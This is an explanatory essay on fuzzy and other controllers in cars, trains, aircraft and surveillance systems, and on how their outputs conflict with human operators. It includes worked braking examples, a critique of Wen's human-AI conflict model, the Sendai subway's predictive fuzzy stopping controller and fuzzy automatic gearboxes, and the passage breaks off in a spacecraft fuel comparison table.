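# Fuzzy logic and AI controllers in cars, aircraft and surveillance systems, and their conflicts with human operators

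## Controllers, operators and what counts as a conflict

Fuzzy logic is a form of reasoning in which a statement can be partly true. A gap of 30 metres to the car in front might count as "short" to degree 0.6, whereas ordinary logic allows only yes or no. Engineers use fuzzy logic to build controllers, the parts of a machine that turn sensor readings into a command, an instruction or an alert. Cars, aircraft and surveillance systems contain fuzzy controllers, as well as older ones that follow fixed formulas and newer ones that run on neural networks. Most controllers work alongside an operator, the person who drives, flies, supervises or checks the system, and their output does not always match the operator's judgement.

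A controller works in a loop. A sensor measures something, such as speed or distance, and the controller compares the reading with a target or a rule and works out a command. An actuator (a brake, a valve, a motor that moves a wing flap) carries out the command. The car or aircraft responds, and the sensor measures again. The operator forms another loop around the same machine. She looks at the road or the instruments, decides what to do, and moves a pedal or a switch. The two loops may use different information. Surveillance systems often have no actuator, and their output is an alert on a screen that changes nothing until someone acts on it.

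A controller in this sense is never a person. Someone who directs air traffic is an air traffic controller.

### Three kinds of controller

Conventional automation follows formulas or yes/no logic that engineers wrote. A washing machine, for example, fills to a set level, heats to a set temperature and turns the drum for a set time. *Transitioning to human interaction with AI systems* (Xu, Dainoff and colleagues, 2021) classes washing machines with lifts and aircraft autopilots. All of them do well-defined tasks with predictable results, and a person has to take over when something happens that the designers did not provide for.

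A fuzzy controller also follows rules that people wrote, but its conditions hold to a degree between 0 and 1. For example, a room heater might have the rules "if the room is cold, heat strongly" and "if the room is mild, heat gently". At 17 degrees, the designer might count the room as cold to degree 0.3 and mild to degree 0.7. The heater then runs between the two settings, nearer the gentle one. A plain thermostat set to 18 degrees would just switch on.

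A trained controller gets its behaviour wholly or partly from a neural network, a large calculation whose numbers developers adjust until it fits a set of examples. In a smart speaker that turns on a lamp, the microphone is the sensor and the network converts sound into words, though nobody wrote a rule for what "lamp" sounds like. A car that used a network to detect pedestrians in camera images and a fixed formula to calculate brake pressure would also have a trained controller, because a mistake by the network directly affects the braking.

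### Which of these count as AI

The loosest use of "AI" comes from research on the safety of industrial plants. In *Alert of the Second Decision-maker*, Wen (2023) finds "the basic units of AI" in any machine that can take a reading, work out a command and carry it out. He admits that "human-machine conflict" would describe his subject more closely, but prefers "human-AI conflict" because it emphasizes the machine's ability to perceive and process information. His best-known example, the Boeing 737 MAX, involved conventional flight software. The experiments in his doctoral thesis, *Risk Identification and Assessment of Human-Machine Conflict* (Wen, 2023), also used conventional software. They simulated a standard feedback controller, which corrects according to the size, build-up and rate of change of an error, and a predictive controller, which computes its next commands from equations for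 the plant, and neither learns from data.

Xu and colleagues define the word much more narrowly. They reserve it for systems that have some human-like cognitive ability, such as recognising patterns, learning or reasoning, and that may produce results their designers didn't expect. They concede that researchers dispute the boundary and that some of the abilities they list may not exist yet.

European law uses a different test. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain that, under the EU's AI Act, the test is whether a system *infers* how to produce its outputs. It need not keep learning once in use. The definition covers machine learning and systems that reason from knowledge encoded by human experts, but not software that only executes rules defined by people.

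It is arguable whether a fuzzy controller counts as AI under the Commission's guidelines, which never mention fuzzy logic. Its rules encode expert knowledge and an inference procedure combines them, which suggests that it is AI. But they are also fixed rules that people wrote from experience, which the Commission excludes. The Commission's own examples differ on this point. The guidelines list early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, but some pages later they use "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" as a contrast. The civil liberties group ICCL had already criticised the version published in February 2025 as unclear, in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

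To explain why a person and a machine came into conflict, it helps far more to know where the machine's command came from than to know the controller's label, which explains very little. A fixed formula can counteract a pilot's inputs as strongly as a neural network can.

### Three levels of conflict

Wen defines a conflict as a difference between operator and machine in the observation, interpretation or action of one or more variables. An invented case shows all three. A car travels at 50 km/h, and its speed sensor fails and reports 0. The driver, looking at the road, sees 50. Write x_A for the machine's observation and x_H for the human's. The observation difference is

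x_A − x_H = 0 − 50 = −50 km/h.

Suppose the car also has a badly designed automatic parking brake. Its logic classes the car as parked, while the driver knows that it is moving. That is a conflict of interpretation. Wen writes each party's verdict as a list with a single 1 in it, here (1, 0) for "parked" and (0, 1) for "moving", and any non-zero difference between the lists is a conflict. Then the controller applies the parking brake at 100% and the driver wants 0%. With u for the command, the action difference is

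u_A − u_H = 100 − 0 = 100 percentage points.

In Wen's account, a conflict typically follows this path, from a difference in observation to one in interpretation and then to one in action. A conflict can also start at interpretation, when operator and controller both register the same shape on the road but only one takes it for an obstacle. Phantom braking, where a car brakes for nothing, can look like this to the driver. Or a conflict can start directly at action, as when a driver hits the wrong pedal. In each case, the result shows up in the next round of observations, so a conflict over braking can lead to a new disagreement about speed.

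Wen names four causes: sensor faults, cyberattacks, human error and sabotage. He treats each as a quantity added to the normal reading x_N. The machine's observation is x_N plus any sensor fault f_S and cyberattack f_C. The human's is x_N plus any human error f_H and sabotage f_I. Subtract one from the other and x_N drops out:

x_A − x_H = f_S + f_C − f_H − f_I.

In the car, f_S is −50 and the rest are zero.

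Because the difference measures only whether the driver and the controller agree, it can be zero when both are wrong. If the driver believed a dashboard fed by the same dead sensor, for example, x_H would also be 0 and the difference would vanish.

The other problem is that Wen attributes every observation difference to a fault or an attack, and lists no other causes for the later levels. *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?* (Matthews, Cumings and colleagues, 2026) takes an example from the control literature in which a driver and a steering assistant choose different lines through a bend. The accompanying definition counts a conflict whenever the human's control input is inconsistent with the one the machine expects. This can happen without any malfunction or human error, and both lines may be safe. None of Wen's causes explains such a case, although his definition of conflict includes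 it. Matthews and colleagues think that control-based definitions, including the one they quote, may also miss "reasonable disagreements", where each side has grounds for its judgment. That gap seems to matter more for surveillance, where the dispute is often over what a scene means, than for braking.

The thesis adds two conditions that the shorter paper leaves out. The first is that a difference in observation counts only if it exceeds one standard deviation of the normal fluctuation, to exclude ordinary noise. This threshold is low, since about a third of harmless differences would exceed it if they are normally distributed, as Wen assumes. He grants that the limit may be strict. The second, more useful condition is that a real conflict of action requires the controller to have equal or higher priority than the operator. Otherwise the operator can bypass it.

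### The risk formula

Wen goes on to put a number on the danger. Risk is probability times severity, R = P × S, and severity grows exponentially with the size d of the difference:

S = e^d − 1.

In the car with the dead sensor, d is 50 in kilometres per hour, and S is about 5 × 10²¹. In metres per second, the same difference is 13.9, and S is about 1.1 million. The choice of units can also reverse the ranking of two conflicts. The speed error is worse than a 20-metre error in the distance to the next car if speed is in km/h (50 against 20), but less serious if it is in m/s (13.9 against 20). This flaw matters because Wen wants to grade the risk and use the grade to decide when to change strategy. Dividing d by a reference difference, such as the largest tolerable one, would remove the units, but someone would have to justify the reference.

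Interpretation conflicts have a related problem. For these, Wen measures d by cross-entropy, a measure from information theory that compares two sets of probabilities. If the operator and controller both assign a 50% probability to an object being a pedestrian, they agree completely, but the cross-entropy is 0.69 and S is 1.

The probability is in worse shape. Up to a maximum difference d_max, Wen gives it as

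P = BETA.INV(P, α, β),

and from d_max onwards as 1. BETA.INV is a spreadsheet function that reads a value off a curve whose shape α and β determine. P stands on both sides, so one would need to know P in order to compute it, and d does no work except to choose between the two lines. This is probably a slip. In the thesis chapter on cyberattacks Wen feeds the same function a scaled difference, the distance of a command from its normal setting divided by half the available range. Putting d/d_max in place of the P on the right would give a curve that climbs from 0 to 1, which is what he describes in words. It would still leave α and β to choose.

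Accident records could settle that choice, but the paper includes none. The formulas also vary between works. Severity is an exponential in the paper, a squared deviation in the thesis chapter on cyberattacks and a beta curve in the chapter on sensor faults. Wen tested the thesis versions only in simulation. In one run, the level sensor on an oil and gas separator shows the oil rising while the operator's gauge shows it falling. The controller closes a valve as the operator opens it. After more than seven minutes, the valve breaks, and the tank overflows 20 seconds later. The simulated operator was itself a simple controller that responds in proportion to the error, which is very different from how a frightened or distracted person behaves. In *A risk-based model for human-artificial intelligence conflict resolution in process systems*, Wen and Khan (2024) later proposed a model for choosing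 how to resolve such conflicts, again using a separator as the example.

The thesis's way of sorting conflicts is still useful, because each kind needs a different repair. If the parties first differed over the reading, the repair is a spare sensor; if over its meaning, a clearer display; if over the command, a change in who can overrule whom. The thesis also tracks whether a difference is growing or shrinking, and the direction of a trend does not depend on units. In the separator run, the gap between the two readings kept widening until the valve failed. One could base a warning on that trend alone, without the exponential.

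### Advising, sharing control and acting alone

How a conflict plays out depends heavily on the controller's role. A well-known scale by Sheridan and Verplank (1978) has ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, reprints the scale to criticise it, but its levels are useful for classifying machines.

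An advisory controller leaves the operator in command. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action; at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves. Surveillance alerts are usually advisory. Matthews and colleagues report that operators commonly resolve disagreements with automation by ignoring it and returning to their own judgment, which is a mistake when the machine is right. The opposite error is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself.

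In shared control, the operator and the controller act on the same steering wheel, pedal or control surface at the same time. The separator valve was an example. Shared control fits poorly on the ten-level scale because most of its levels assign each decision to either the operator or the controller. Shneiderman objects more broadly that the scale makes more automation look like less human control, when good design can provide plenty of both.

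A controller that acts alone sits at level 7 or above, where the computer executes first and informs the human afterwards, or not at all. Shneiderman's examples include airbags and anti-lock brakes, which leave no time for anyone to intervene. Conflict can remain at these levels, because a driver may still be pressing the pedal when anti-lock brakes release the wheels. Wen expects conflict to disappear under full automation, which may be true once nobody is supervising. The European Commission points out that a recommendation becomes a decision when a system applies it automatically. For example, a surveillance system that only advises operators begins to act alone if its alerts are connected to a door lock, even though the software that raises them hasn't changed.

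Authority is the power to make one's command take effect when the other party commands something else. An override is an action by which one party cancels or outweighs the other's command. Either the human or the machine can override the other. A driver can cancel cruise control by braking, while envelope protection, a kind of flight control logic, stops or discourages a pilot from exceeding limits of speed, angle or load. A machine can also have authority over another machine. For example, a runtime monitor is a simple, separately checked program that watches a complex controller and replaces its command when that command would be unsafe. Authority and overrides do not help an operator who believes the controller is in one mode when it is in another. This mode confusion is a conflict of interpretation, and it can arise even when every sensor is working.

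## How a fuzzy controller turns sensor readings into a command

A fuzzy controller takes in exact numbers and puts out an exact number, and only the words in its rules are fuzzy. Lotfi Zadeh, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, worked out the mathematics for such words in 1965 by defining the fuzzy set, which something can partly belong to. A membership function is a curve that gives the degree of belonging, μ, for every possible reading.

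### A braking example

Suppose a car's brake controller reads the gap to the car in front and the closing speed, which is how fast that gap is shrinking. The designer counts any gap up to 20 metres as fully "short" and any gap from 40 metres upwards as not short at all, with a straight line in between. For a gap of g metres between those limits,

μ_short = (40 − g) / 20.

"Long" is the opposite, so μ_long = 1 − μ_short. For a closing speed of v metres per second, "fast" begins at 5 and is fully true from 15:

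μ_fast = (v − 5) / 10,

and "slow" is 1 − μ_fast.

The car is now 30 metres behind another and closing at 8 m/s. The gap is short to degree 0.5 and long to degree 0.5. The closing speed is fast to degree 0.3 and slow to degree 0.7. These degrees depend on where the designer drew the curves. If the curve for "short" fell to zero at 45 metres instead of 40, the same gap would be short to degree 0.6.

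Four rules cover the combinations, beginning with "if the gap is short and the closing speed is fast, brake at 80%". Each rule joins two conditions with "and". The strength of the rule is usually the smaller of the degrees to which its two conditions are true.

| Conditions | Strength | Braking | Strength × braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and fast | min(0.5, 0.3) = 0.3 | 80% | 24 |
| Short and slow | min(0.5, 0.7) = 0.5 | 40% | 20 |
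| Long and fast | min(0.5, 0.3) = 0.3 | 40% | 12 |
| Long and slow | min(0.5, 0.7) = 0.5 | 0% | 0 |

All four rules apply at once, each to some degree, and the controller has to reduce them to one number. Here it takes the average of the four braking levels, weighted by strength:

(24 + 20 + 12 + 0) / (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.5) = 56 / 1.6 = 35%.

The 35% figure comes from blending the four rules, none of which contains it, and this blending makes the braking smooth. If the same rules used yes/no logic, with "short" meaning under 30 metres and "fast" meaning over 10 m/s, they would give no braking at 31 metres and 40% at 29. Between those two distances, the fuzzy controller's braking rises from about 34% to about 36%.

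Taking the minimum is a convention. Some designers multiply the two degrees instead, which gives strengths of 0.15, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.35, and a command of 32%. The theory gives no reason to prefer either answer, so a designer has to try both on the road or in a simulator.

The same two readings always produce the same 35%, because the calculation involves no chance or learning. An engineer could work out the command for every combination of readings in advance and store the results in a table. Once built, this controller is as repeatable as conventional automation, but it differs in how its designers arrived at the numbers.

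### Mamdani's method and Takagi and Sugeno's

Ebrahim Mamdani, a control engineer at Queen Mary College in London, and his student Seto Assilian built an early fuzzy controller in the 1970s to run a small steam engine. In Mamdani's method, the conclusion of a rule is a fuzzy set too. A rule ends in "brake moderately" instead of "brake at 40%", with a curve that peaks at 40% and falls away on both sides. The controller cuts off the top of that curve at the rule's strength, so a rule with strength 0.3 leaves a flat-topped shape no higher than 0.3. It then overlays all the cut shapes, keeps the highest value at each point, and takes the centre of gravity of the combined shape as its command.

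In the braking example, the conclusions might be "none", "moderate" and "hard", drawn as triangles that peak at 0%, 40% and 80% and reach zero 40 points to either side. If the triangles may run past the ends of the scale, the centre of gravity lies at 34%, almost the same as before. It rises to 45% if the designer cuts them off at 0% and 100%. The triangle for "none" then loses its left half, which moves its own centre of gravity to 13%. The car would therefore apply its brakes at 13% even with a long gap and a slow closing speed, a fault nobody would notice by reading the rules.

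In 1985, Tomohiro Takagi and Michio Sugeno published a method that replaces the concluding curve with a formula. The 35% calculation is the simplest case of their method, in which each formula is a fixed number. A fuller version of the rule for a short gap and fast closing might be "brake at 10% for every metre per second of closing speed, up to 100%". At 8 m/s that still gives 80%, and the overall command stays at 35%. At 10 m/s it gives 100%, and the overall command is 45%, compared with 40% using the fixed number.

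Mamdani's rules are closer to what a driver would say, which helps when the rules come from interviews. Takagi and Sugeno's rules need less computing. Their conclusions are ordinary formulas, so engineers can also fit the coefficients to recorded data and use standard mathematics to check whether the machine will settle or oscillate. However, fitting blurs the boundary between fuzzy and trained controllers. If a neural network sets the coefficients, the controller is a trained one, even if it still looks like a list of if-then rules.

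### Partly true and probable

In the braking example, the degree of 0.5 expresses how well the word "short" fits a gap of 30 metres. It does not express doubt about the sensor's measurement, and it is not a probability. A 50% probability would mean that the gap is either short or not and the controller lacks the information to tell which.

Suppose a faulty radar leaves two equally likely possibilities, a car at 10 metres or a car at 50 metres, and the software passes the average, 30 metres, to the controller. With a closing speed of 8 m/s, the controller brakes at 35%. The same rules would give 52% for a gap of 10 metres and 12% for 50 metres, so the car brakes too gently if the gap is 10 metres and too hard if it is 50.

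Degrees also combine differently from probabilities. The gap in the example is "short and not short" to degree min(0.5, 0.5) = 0.5, which reasonably describes a middling gap, whereas the probability that a statement is both true and false is always zero.

A surveillance operator can run into the same confusion when a screen shows "loitering 0.7". The number might be the estimated probability that the person is loitering, or it might be how well "loitering" describes someone who has stood by a door for four minutes. A guard could check a probability against past alerts with the same score, about seven in ten of which should have been correct. A degree of membership can't be checked this way, because it depends on how someone chose to define "loitering".

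### Predictive fuzzy control on the Sendai subway

The four braking rules go straight from the present situation to a command, without predicting where the car will end up. Engineers at Hitachi, the Japanese manufacturer, came to think that trains needed that prediction. Hirota recounts in *Industrial Applications and Education on Fuzzy Systems in Japan* that Hitachi had already automated trains in Sapporo with PID control, the standard feedback method that Wen simulated. Even after retuning, the trains did not match skilled drivers overall on measures including stopping position, electricity use, running time and comfort. The engineers eventually decided that the drivers were better because they looked ahead.

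In *A Fuzzy Control for Train Automatic Stop Control*, Yasunobu, Miyamoto and Ihara (1983; English version 2002) turned this idea into a method called predictive fuzzy control. A Mamdani-type rule has the form "if x is A and y is B, then give command U", while a predictive rule has the form "if command C would make x A and y B, then give command C". The controller calculates the outcome of each available command and uses the fuzzy rules to rate it.

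A subway train brakes in steps, called notches. The controller starts when the train passes a marker on the track before the station. It measures speed by counting pulses from the turning wheels, about one per centimetre travelled, so a reading taken over a tenth of a second is precise only to the nearest 0.36 km/h. The braking is even less certain, because pad friction, air pressure and the weight of the passengers can shift the actual deceleration by about 30% either way. At 36 km/h, a notch that should slow the train by 1 m/s every second stops it in 50 metres. If the brakes are 30% weaker, the same notch takes 71 metres.

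The rules came from drivers' descriptions of what they did. They kept the brake at one notch if that would stop the train well. If not, they moved to a nearby notch that would stop it accurately, and they avoided frequent changes because passengers feel each one. The controller makes the same choice every 100 milliseconds. It forecasts the stopping point for the present notch and for changes of up to three notches in either direction, scores the results and applies the highest-scoring option.

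Two membership functions rate the stop. A stop is "good" to degree 1 anywhere within a permitted error and to a lower degree beyond it, but it is "accurate" to degree 1 only at the mark. A third function rates comfort by the time since the last notch change. For one second after any change, "comfort is good" has degree 0. It then climbs to 1, over half a second if the last change was one notch and over a second and a half if it was three. The controller needs only a good stop to hold the present notch but needs both an accurate stop and good comfort to change it, so holding has an advantage.

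This example uses an invented permitted error of 20 cm. If the train would stop 15 cm past the mark on its present notch, that stop is good to degree 1. One more notch would stop it only 5 cm short, but this is accurate to degree 20/(5 + 20) = 0.8, so the controller holds the present notch. Then the brakes weaken. Holding would now stop the train 60 cm past the mark, which is good only to degree 20/60 = 0.33. An extra notch would stop it 10 cm short, which is accurate to degree 20/(10 + 20) = 0.67. But if the last one-notch change was 1.1 seconds ago, comfort is good only to degree 0.2, so the minimum for changing is 0.2 and the controller still holds. A tenth of a second later, comfort has risen to 0.4, which is higher than 0.33, and the controller adds the notch.

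The controller does not average commands at the end, because a blend of "hold" and "three notches more" would be a setting whose result it had not forecast. *鉄道車両用制御エレクトロニクスの動向*, an overview of train electronics by Hitachi engineers 大村, 秋山 and 小野関 (1986), describes the scoring a little differently, with the controller adding up the scores for each command and picking the highest total. A comfortable ride could then make up for a poor stop, which using the minimum score prevents. The description may just be a loose summary.

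The command depends on the forecast, which in turn depends on knowing how strong the brakes are. The 1983 design estimates this while the train is moving. When a notch has stayed the same for about two seconds, the controller calculates the actual deceleration from the distance covered and uses that figure from then on. Estimating brake strength remains a weak point of automatic stopping with any type of controller. *Development of Automatic Parameter Tuning for Train Automatic Stop Control Device* (Oda, Niimi and Maki, 2016) still explains that stops are hard to keep accurate because a vehicle's characteristics are hard to measure in real time.

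### Simulated and real results

Yasunobu and colleagues compared their controller with PID control in a computer simulation of a 129-tonne train on level track and slight slopes, with brakes at normal strength, 30% stronger and 30% weaker. Each method did best at what it was designed to do. The fuzzy controller changed notches about half as often and stopped within about 10 cm of the mark, while PID control followed a fixed speed pattern more closely, even with disturbances. Yasunobu and colleagues dismissed that measure as unimportant for driving a train. Passengers would presumably agree, since they notice jerks and misplaced doors but not the speed pattern.

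The 1986 Hitachi overview reported a second simulation, which modelled a whole line in "S city", evidently Sendai. The two controllers' average speeds were almost identical, at 31.7 to 31.8 km/h, so their electricity use can be compared fairly.

| | Up line, fuzzy | Up line, PID | Down line, fuzzy | Down line, PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of stopping error | 5.4 cm | 11.6 cm | 7.1 cm | 10.7 cm |
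| Largest stopping error | 10.5 cm | 33.5 cm | 25.4 cm | 34.4 cm |
| Electricity used | 95.0 kWh | 97.3 kWh | 91.2 kWh | 94.3 kWh |

The fuzzy controller does better in every row, but its worst stop on the down line misses by 25 cm, so the 10 cm accuracy of the first simulation did not always hold. The electricity saving is small, about 2% in one direction and 3% in the other.

Togai (1990), in workshop slides for a company that sold fuzzy logic chips, later gave larger figures, crediting the Sendai system with stops three times as accurate, half as many changes of power setting and 10% less power use. A chart in the slides compares fuzzy control with PID control on stopping accuracy and number of command changes, so PID control was probably the baseline for the first two figures. The chart's caption does not identify the results as measurements from passenger service. The slides also date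 the start of service to 1986, a year too early. They list 3,000 runs with empty trains and 300,000 simulations before the authorities gave permission, which is consistent with Hirota's account that nearly eight years passed between the start of the project and the first passengers.

The line opened on 15 July 1987. *仙台市地下鉄の鉄道トータルシステム* (佐藤, 大島 and colleagues, 1988), a joint account by the city's transport bureau and Hitachi, reports that comfort, stopping accuracy and energy use all improved, but gives no numbers. Hirota calls the earlier field test in Sapporo a success, also without numbers. None of these accounts gives a stopping error measured in passenger service. The evidence for the controller's accuracy is therefore limited to simulations by the company that built it and a transport authority's acceptance of it after long testing.

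The 1988 account describes in more detail how the controller works with its operator and with other machines. Each train has a crew of one. The fuzzy controller drives from departure to the next stop, and a conventional system, automatic train control (ATC), serves as its backup. ATC brakes the train if it exceeds the speed limit, whether the controller or the crew member is driving. 佐藤 and colleagues hoped that automatic driving would leave the crew member more attention for emergencies. They split the onboard equipment between two processors, one for driving and one for data and announcements, so that a single breakdown would not force the crew member to do both jobs at once. They also called the if-then rules "AI", a label that seemed natural in 1988 even for a controller that learned nothing from data.

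ATC limits a train's speed but does not stop it at the right spot. On 31 December 2020, a Sendai train overran a platform by 23 metres while a driver was operating it by hand under ATC. *地下鉄南北線のオーバーランについて* (2020), a notice from the city's transport bureau (仙台市交通局), attributes the overrun to an operating error during training. Trains on the line normally run automatically, and drivers take over about once a month to keep up their skills. The automatic system was not driving, so the incident is not evidence about its accuracy, but it suggests that a driver with so little practice may struggle when the automatic system fails.

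### Where the rules fail

A missing rule may go unnoticed. If the designer of the braking example forgot the rule for a long gap and fast closing, the command at 30 metres and 8 m/s would be 44/1.3, or 34%, hardly different from the correct 35%. But at 50 metres and 15 m/s, the forgotten rule is the only one with a strength above zero. Without it, the weighted average becomes 0/0, and the controller uses whatever default the programmer chose. If that default is "no braking", the car closes on the one in front at 54 km/h until the gap drops below 40 metres.

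Gaps like this become more likely as a controller grows. Two readings with two words each need four rules to cover every combination, while five readings with five words each need 5⁵ = 3,125. Hitachi's approach avoids much of this growth because its rules describe a few outcomes instead of many situations. The published stopping controller has only nine rules, counting each size of notch change as a separate rule.

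Rules can also contradict each other, and averaging hides the contradiction by producing a compromise. Suppose a box lies in the road. One rule, taken from one driver, is to steer 10 degrees left around an obstacle, and another, taken from a different driver, is to steer 10 degrees right. If both apply with strength 0.5, the average is zero and the car drives into the box. A controller that picks the highest score would choose a side, but with the scores so close, a little sensor noise could make it switch between left and right. Engineers can use formal checks to search for gaps and contradictions in the rules before a system enters service.

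Badly placed membership functions are harder to find because every rule may look sensible. In the braking example, "slow" is fully true for any closing speed below 5 m/s, including negative speeds, when the car in front is pulling away. At a green light, with the other car 10 metres ahead and accelerating, the gap is short and the closing speed is slow, so the controller brakes at 40%. The driver sees the road clearing and presses the accelerator. The driver and the controller both have the right distance and speed, and they conflict only because "slow" includes negative closing speeds. Adding a third word, "opening", with its own rules would fix this.

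The curve for "short" also ignores the car's own speed. At 130 km/h a car covers 40 metres in 1.1 seconds, but the controller treats a 40-metre gap as fully long. If both cars are doing 130, it doesn't brake at all. A driver would probably have eased off well before the gap shrank to 40 metres.

Hirota reports that ten rules taken from experts reproduced expert operation of a water purification plant in Akita, a job that usually takes a newcomer more than five years to learn. But an expert being interviewed mentions what comes to mind, and may leave out a rare case or a reaction that has become second nature. For example, the published stopping rules for the train don't cover wheels that slide on a wet rail. A sliding wheel turns more slowly than the train moves, so the pulse count would make the train seem slower and further from the platform than it was. The forecasts for every notch would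 then be wrong, at least until another track marker corrected the position. An experienced driver might feel the slide and respond to it.

A fuzzy controller that averages its rules gives no sign when a situation barely matches those its experts described. The weighted average divides by the total strength, so when only one rule applies, its strength cancels out. If "short and fast" were the only rule that applied, with a strength of just 0.05, the command would be 0.05 × 80 / 0.05 = 80%, the same as if the rule fitted perfectly. The controller can alert the operator when the total strength falls below some limit, but only if a designer adds that check.

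## Where fuzzy controllers have been installed in cars, aircraft and surveillance

The claim that a machine "uses fuzzy logic" can rest on anything from a patent to a product on sale. Cars offer the best evidence of actual products, because manufacturers fitted fuzzy controllers to automatic gearboxes in the 1990s. Much of the published work on aircraft and surveillance stops at simulation.

### Automatic gearboxes

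An electronic gearbox without fuzzy logic selects a gear from the car's speed and the position of the accelerator pedal. For each gear change, its software stores a line on a graph of these two readings and changes gear when the readings cross it. Skoda's *Automatic Gearbox*, an undated training booklet that covers the Octavia, a family car from 1996, describes how engineers added a second set of lines. One set saved fuel and the other gave stronger acceleration, and the driver chose between them with a switch. Later, the software selected the set for stronger acceleration if the driver pressed the pedal quickly, but it still had no settings between the two.

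Fuzzy logic made the choice gradual. In the Octavia, the rules convert how fast the pedal moves into a "sporty factor" from 0 to 100%, which places the shift point between the economical and sporty shift lines. Suppose the change from third to fourth gear comes at 60 km/h on the economical line and at 90 km/h on the sporty line. If the shift point moves in proportion, a factor of 40% puts the change at 72 km/h. The controller also calculates the resistance on the car to allow for a hill, a trailer or a headwind. It makes a new decision every 20 milliseconds.

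Volkswagen, Skoda's parent company, used the same gearbox, the 01M, in the Golf. *Self-diagnosis function*, part of Volkswagen's workshop manual for Golfs from 1998, labels the control unit "Fuzzy Logic". According to a Volkswagen glossary, this software replaced the driver's switch. Volkswagen's *6-speed automatic transmission 09D* also lists fuzzy shift programmes for the Touareg, an off-road car that went on sale in 2002.

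Evidence for other makers is patchier. Tibbles (2001), in the Australian trade press, described the automatic version of Mitsubishi's Mirage as "fuzzy logic", and Nakashima (1996), in *System and method for the control of shifting of vehicle automatic transmission*, patented a Mitsubishi design that uses fuzzy inference to change down on descents. But *The INVECS-II Electronically Controlled Automatic Transaxles for FWD Passenger Cars*, a summary of the company's gearboxes, mentions adapting to the driver's habits without calling the method fuzzy. At Honda, Arai, Matsui and Yamamoto applied in 1989 for a patent, *Vehicle automatic transmission control system*, on rules taken from an expert driver's judgments, but the application doesn't show that the design was ever sold. Nissan may have got further. Lea and Jani, in *Fuzzy Logic Applications to Expert Systems and Control*, reported in the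 early 1990s that a fuzzy controller had replaced the conventional one in a Nissan model, but testing was unfinished and their information came from Togai, whose company sold fuzzy chips.

The clearest benefit was on hills, where an ordinary automatic may "hunt", repeatedly changing up, losing speed in the higher gear and changing back down. Yamaguchi, Narita and colleagues (1993), in *Automatic Transmission Shift Schedule Control Using Fuzzy Logic*, used fuzzy logic to estimate the gradient and reported that this eliminated hunting. Tani, Yamada and colleagues (1992), in *A Study on Adaptive Automatic Transmission Control*, also used an index of the road's curves as an input to their rules. In road tests under mountain conditions, the gearbox changed gear less often and the drivers braked less.

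### When the gearbox misreads the driver

Yamaguchi and colleagues were still working on how to infer the driver's intention to accelerate. This is harder than estimating the road's gradient, because an engineer can check a gradient estimate with a road survey, but no instrument can check an estimate of what the driver wants. A driver might press the pedal quickly to slip into a gap in traffic and then want to cruise quietly. If the sporty factor stays high, the gearbox holds a lower gear and the engine is louder than she would like. This is a conflict of interpretation, because the controller measured the pedal movement correctly but inferred the wrong intention from it.

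*Inference-based manual pulldown control of an automatic transmission* (Milunas, Motamedi and colleagues, 1994), a patent for the American car maker Saturn, describes fuzzy rules that override the normal shift pattern and shift to a lower gear when the car seems to need engine braking. A driver who lifts off the accelerator and coasts downhill to gather speed for the next climb could find engine braking holding the car back.

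These conflicts are small, but the driver still needs a way to override the gearbox. Once software had replaced the switch, a Golf driver could no longer select a driving style directly. *4-Speed Automatic Transmission (01M)*, from the diagnostic tool maker Ross-Tech, lists codes that turn off the adaptive shifting or force the economy or sport setting, but a driver can hardly recode a gearbox while driving. The Touareg offers more control, with a Sport position on the selector lever and the option to choose gears using the lever or switches on the steering wheel. If the driver stops using the steering wheel switches, the gearbox returns to automatic.

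*Knowledge-Based Fuzzy Control System for Automatic Transmission with Human-Sensitive Inputs* (2024), a preprint, describes a simulated gearbox that illustrates how a designer can settle these conflicts in advance. Car speed, engine speed and the rate at which the throttle opens each produce a score from −1 (change down) to +1 (change up). The controller multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. For example, the car's speed might give 0, a fast-running engine +0.6 and a quick press of the accelerator −1. With every weight at 1, the total is −0.4, which rounds to no change. Doubling the accelerator's weight makes the total −1.4, and the gearbox changes down. The weights therefore determine how much the driver's input counts. The designers chose them by trial and error, comparing versions by the top speed the car reached, which is a poor measure of whether drivers would agree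 with the gear changes.

### Anti-lock brakes

An anti-lock brake tries to keep each wheel close to the point where its tyre grips best. The key reading is the slip ratio:

slip = (car speed − wheel speed) / car speed.

If the car is travelling at 20 m/s and the rim of the wheel is turning at 17 m/s, the slip is 0.15. A locked wheel has a slip of 1. Grip usually peaks at a slip of around 0.1 to 0.2 and then falls, so a wheel that passes the peak soon locks unless the controller reduces the brake pressure.

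Mauer (1995), in *Fuzzy Logic Controller for an ABS Braking System*, designed a controller that estimates the road surface from present and past values of slip and brake pressure, then sets a new pressure. It needs both slip and pressure because a wheel that slips badly under light braking is probably on ice, while the same slip under hard braking may occur on dry asphalt. Mauer tested the controller only in simulation, using a model of a quarter of a car, with rough roads and a very noisy slip signal.

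Intel proposed a family of microcontrollers for fuzzy braking, and Siemens later used a fuzzy coprocessor in brake-by-wire systems, which carry the driver's command electronically. There is much less evidence that anyone sold a car with fuzzy anti-lock brakes than with a fuzzy gearbox. Drivers might not notice whether their anti-lock brakes are fuzzy, because fuzzy and conventional ones override the pedal in the same way.

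In 2015 there was still a serious gap between research on fuzzy control and what manufacturers installed. Fuzzy suspension was especially popular in journals, but reports of industrial versions were rare. SAE International, an engineering society whose papers often describe work close to production, published only a few papers a year on fuzzy systems for cars, with no clear growth. Manufacturers already had conventional methods that worked, and they changed their software cautiously. Interest was strongest in functions that have to characterise the driver, such as cruise control and lane-change assistance. Some engineers expected the gap to close soon. In 2024, 28 years after the Octavia appeared, a preprint described a gearbox that was still confined to simulation. This doesn't suggest that the gap had closed, but a single preprint is weak evidence either way.

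### Spacecraft and aircraft

Lea, of NASA's Johnson Space Center, and Jani, who worked for Togai's company, wrote that fuzzy controllers had used less fuel than the space shuttle's own systems. They compared the systems in five simulated runs in which a controller kept a spacecraft pointing the right way.

| Run | Fuel, conventional (kg) | Fuel, fuzzy (kg) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18.40 | 18.44 | −0.2% |
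| 6 | 8.88 | 9.45 | −6.4% |
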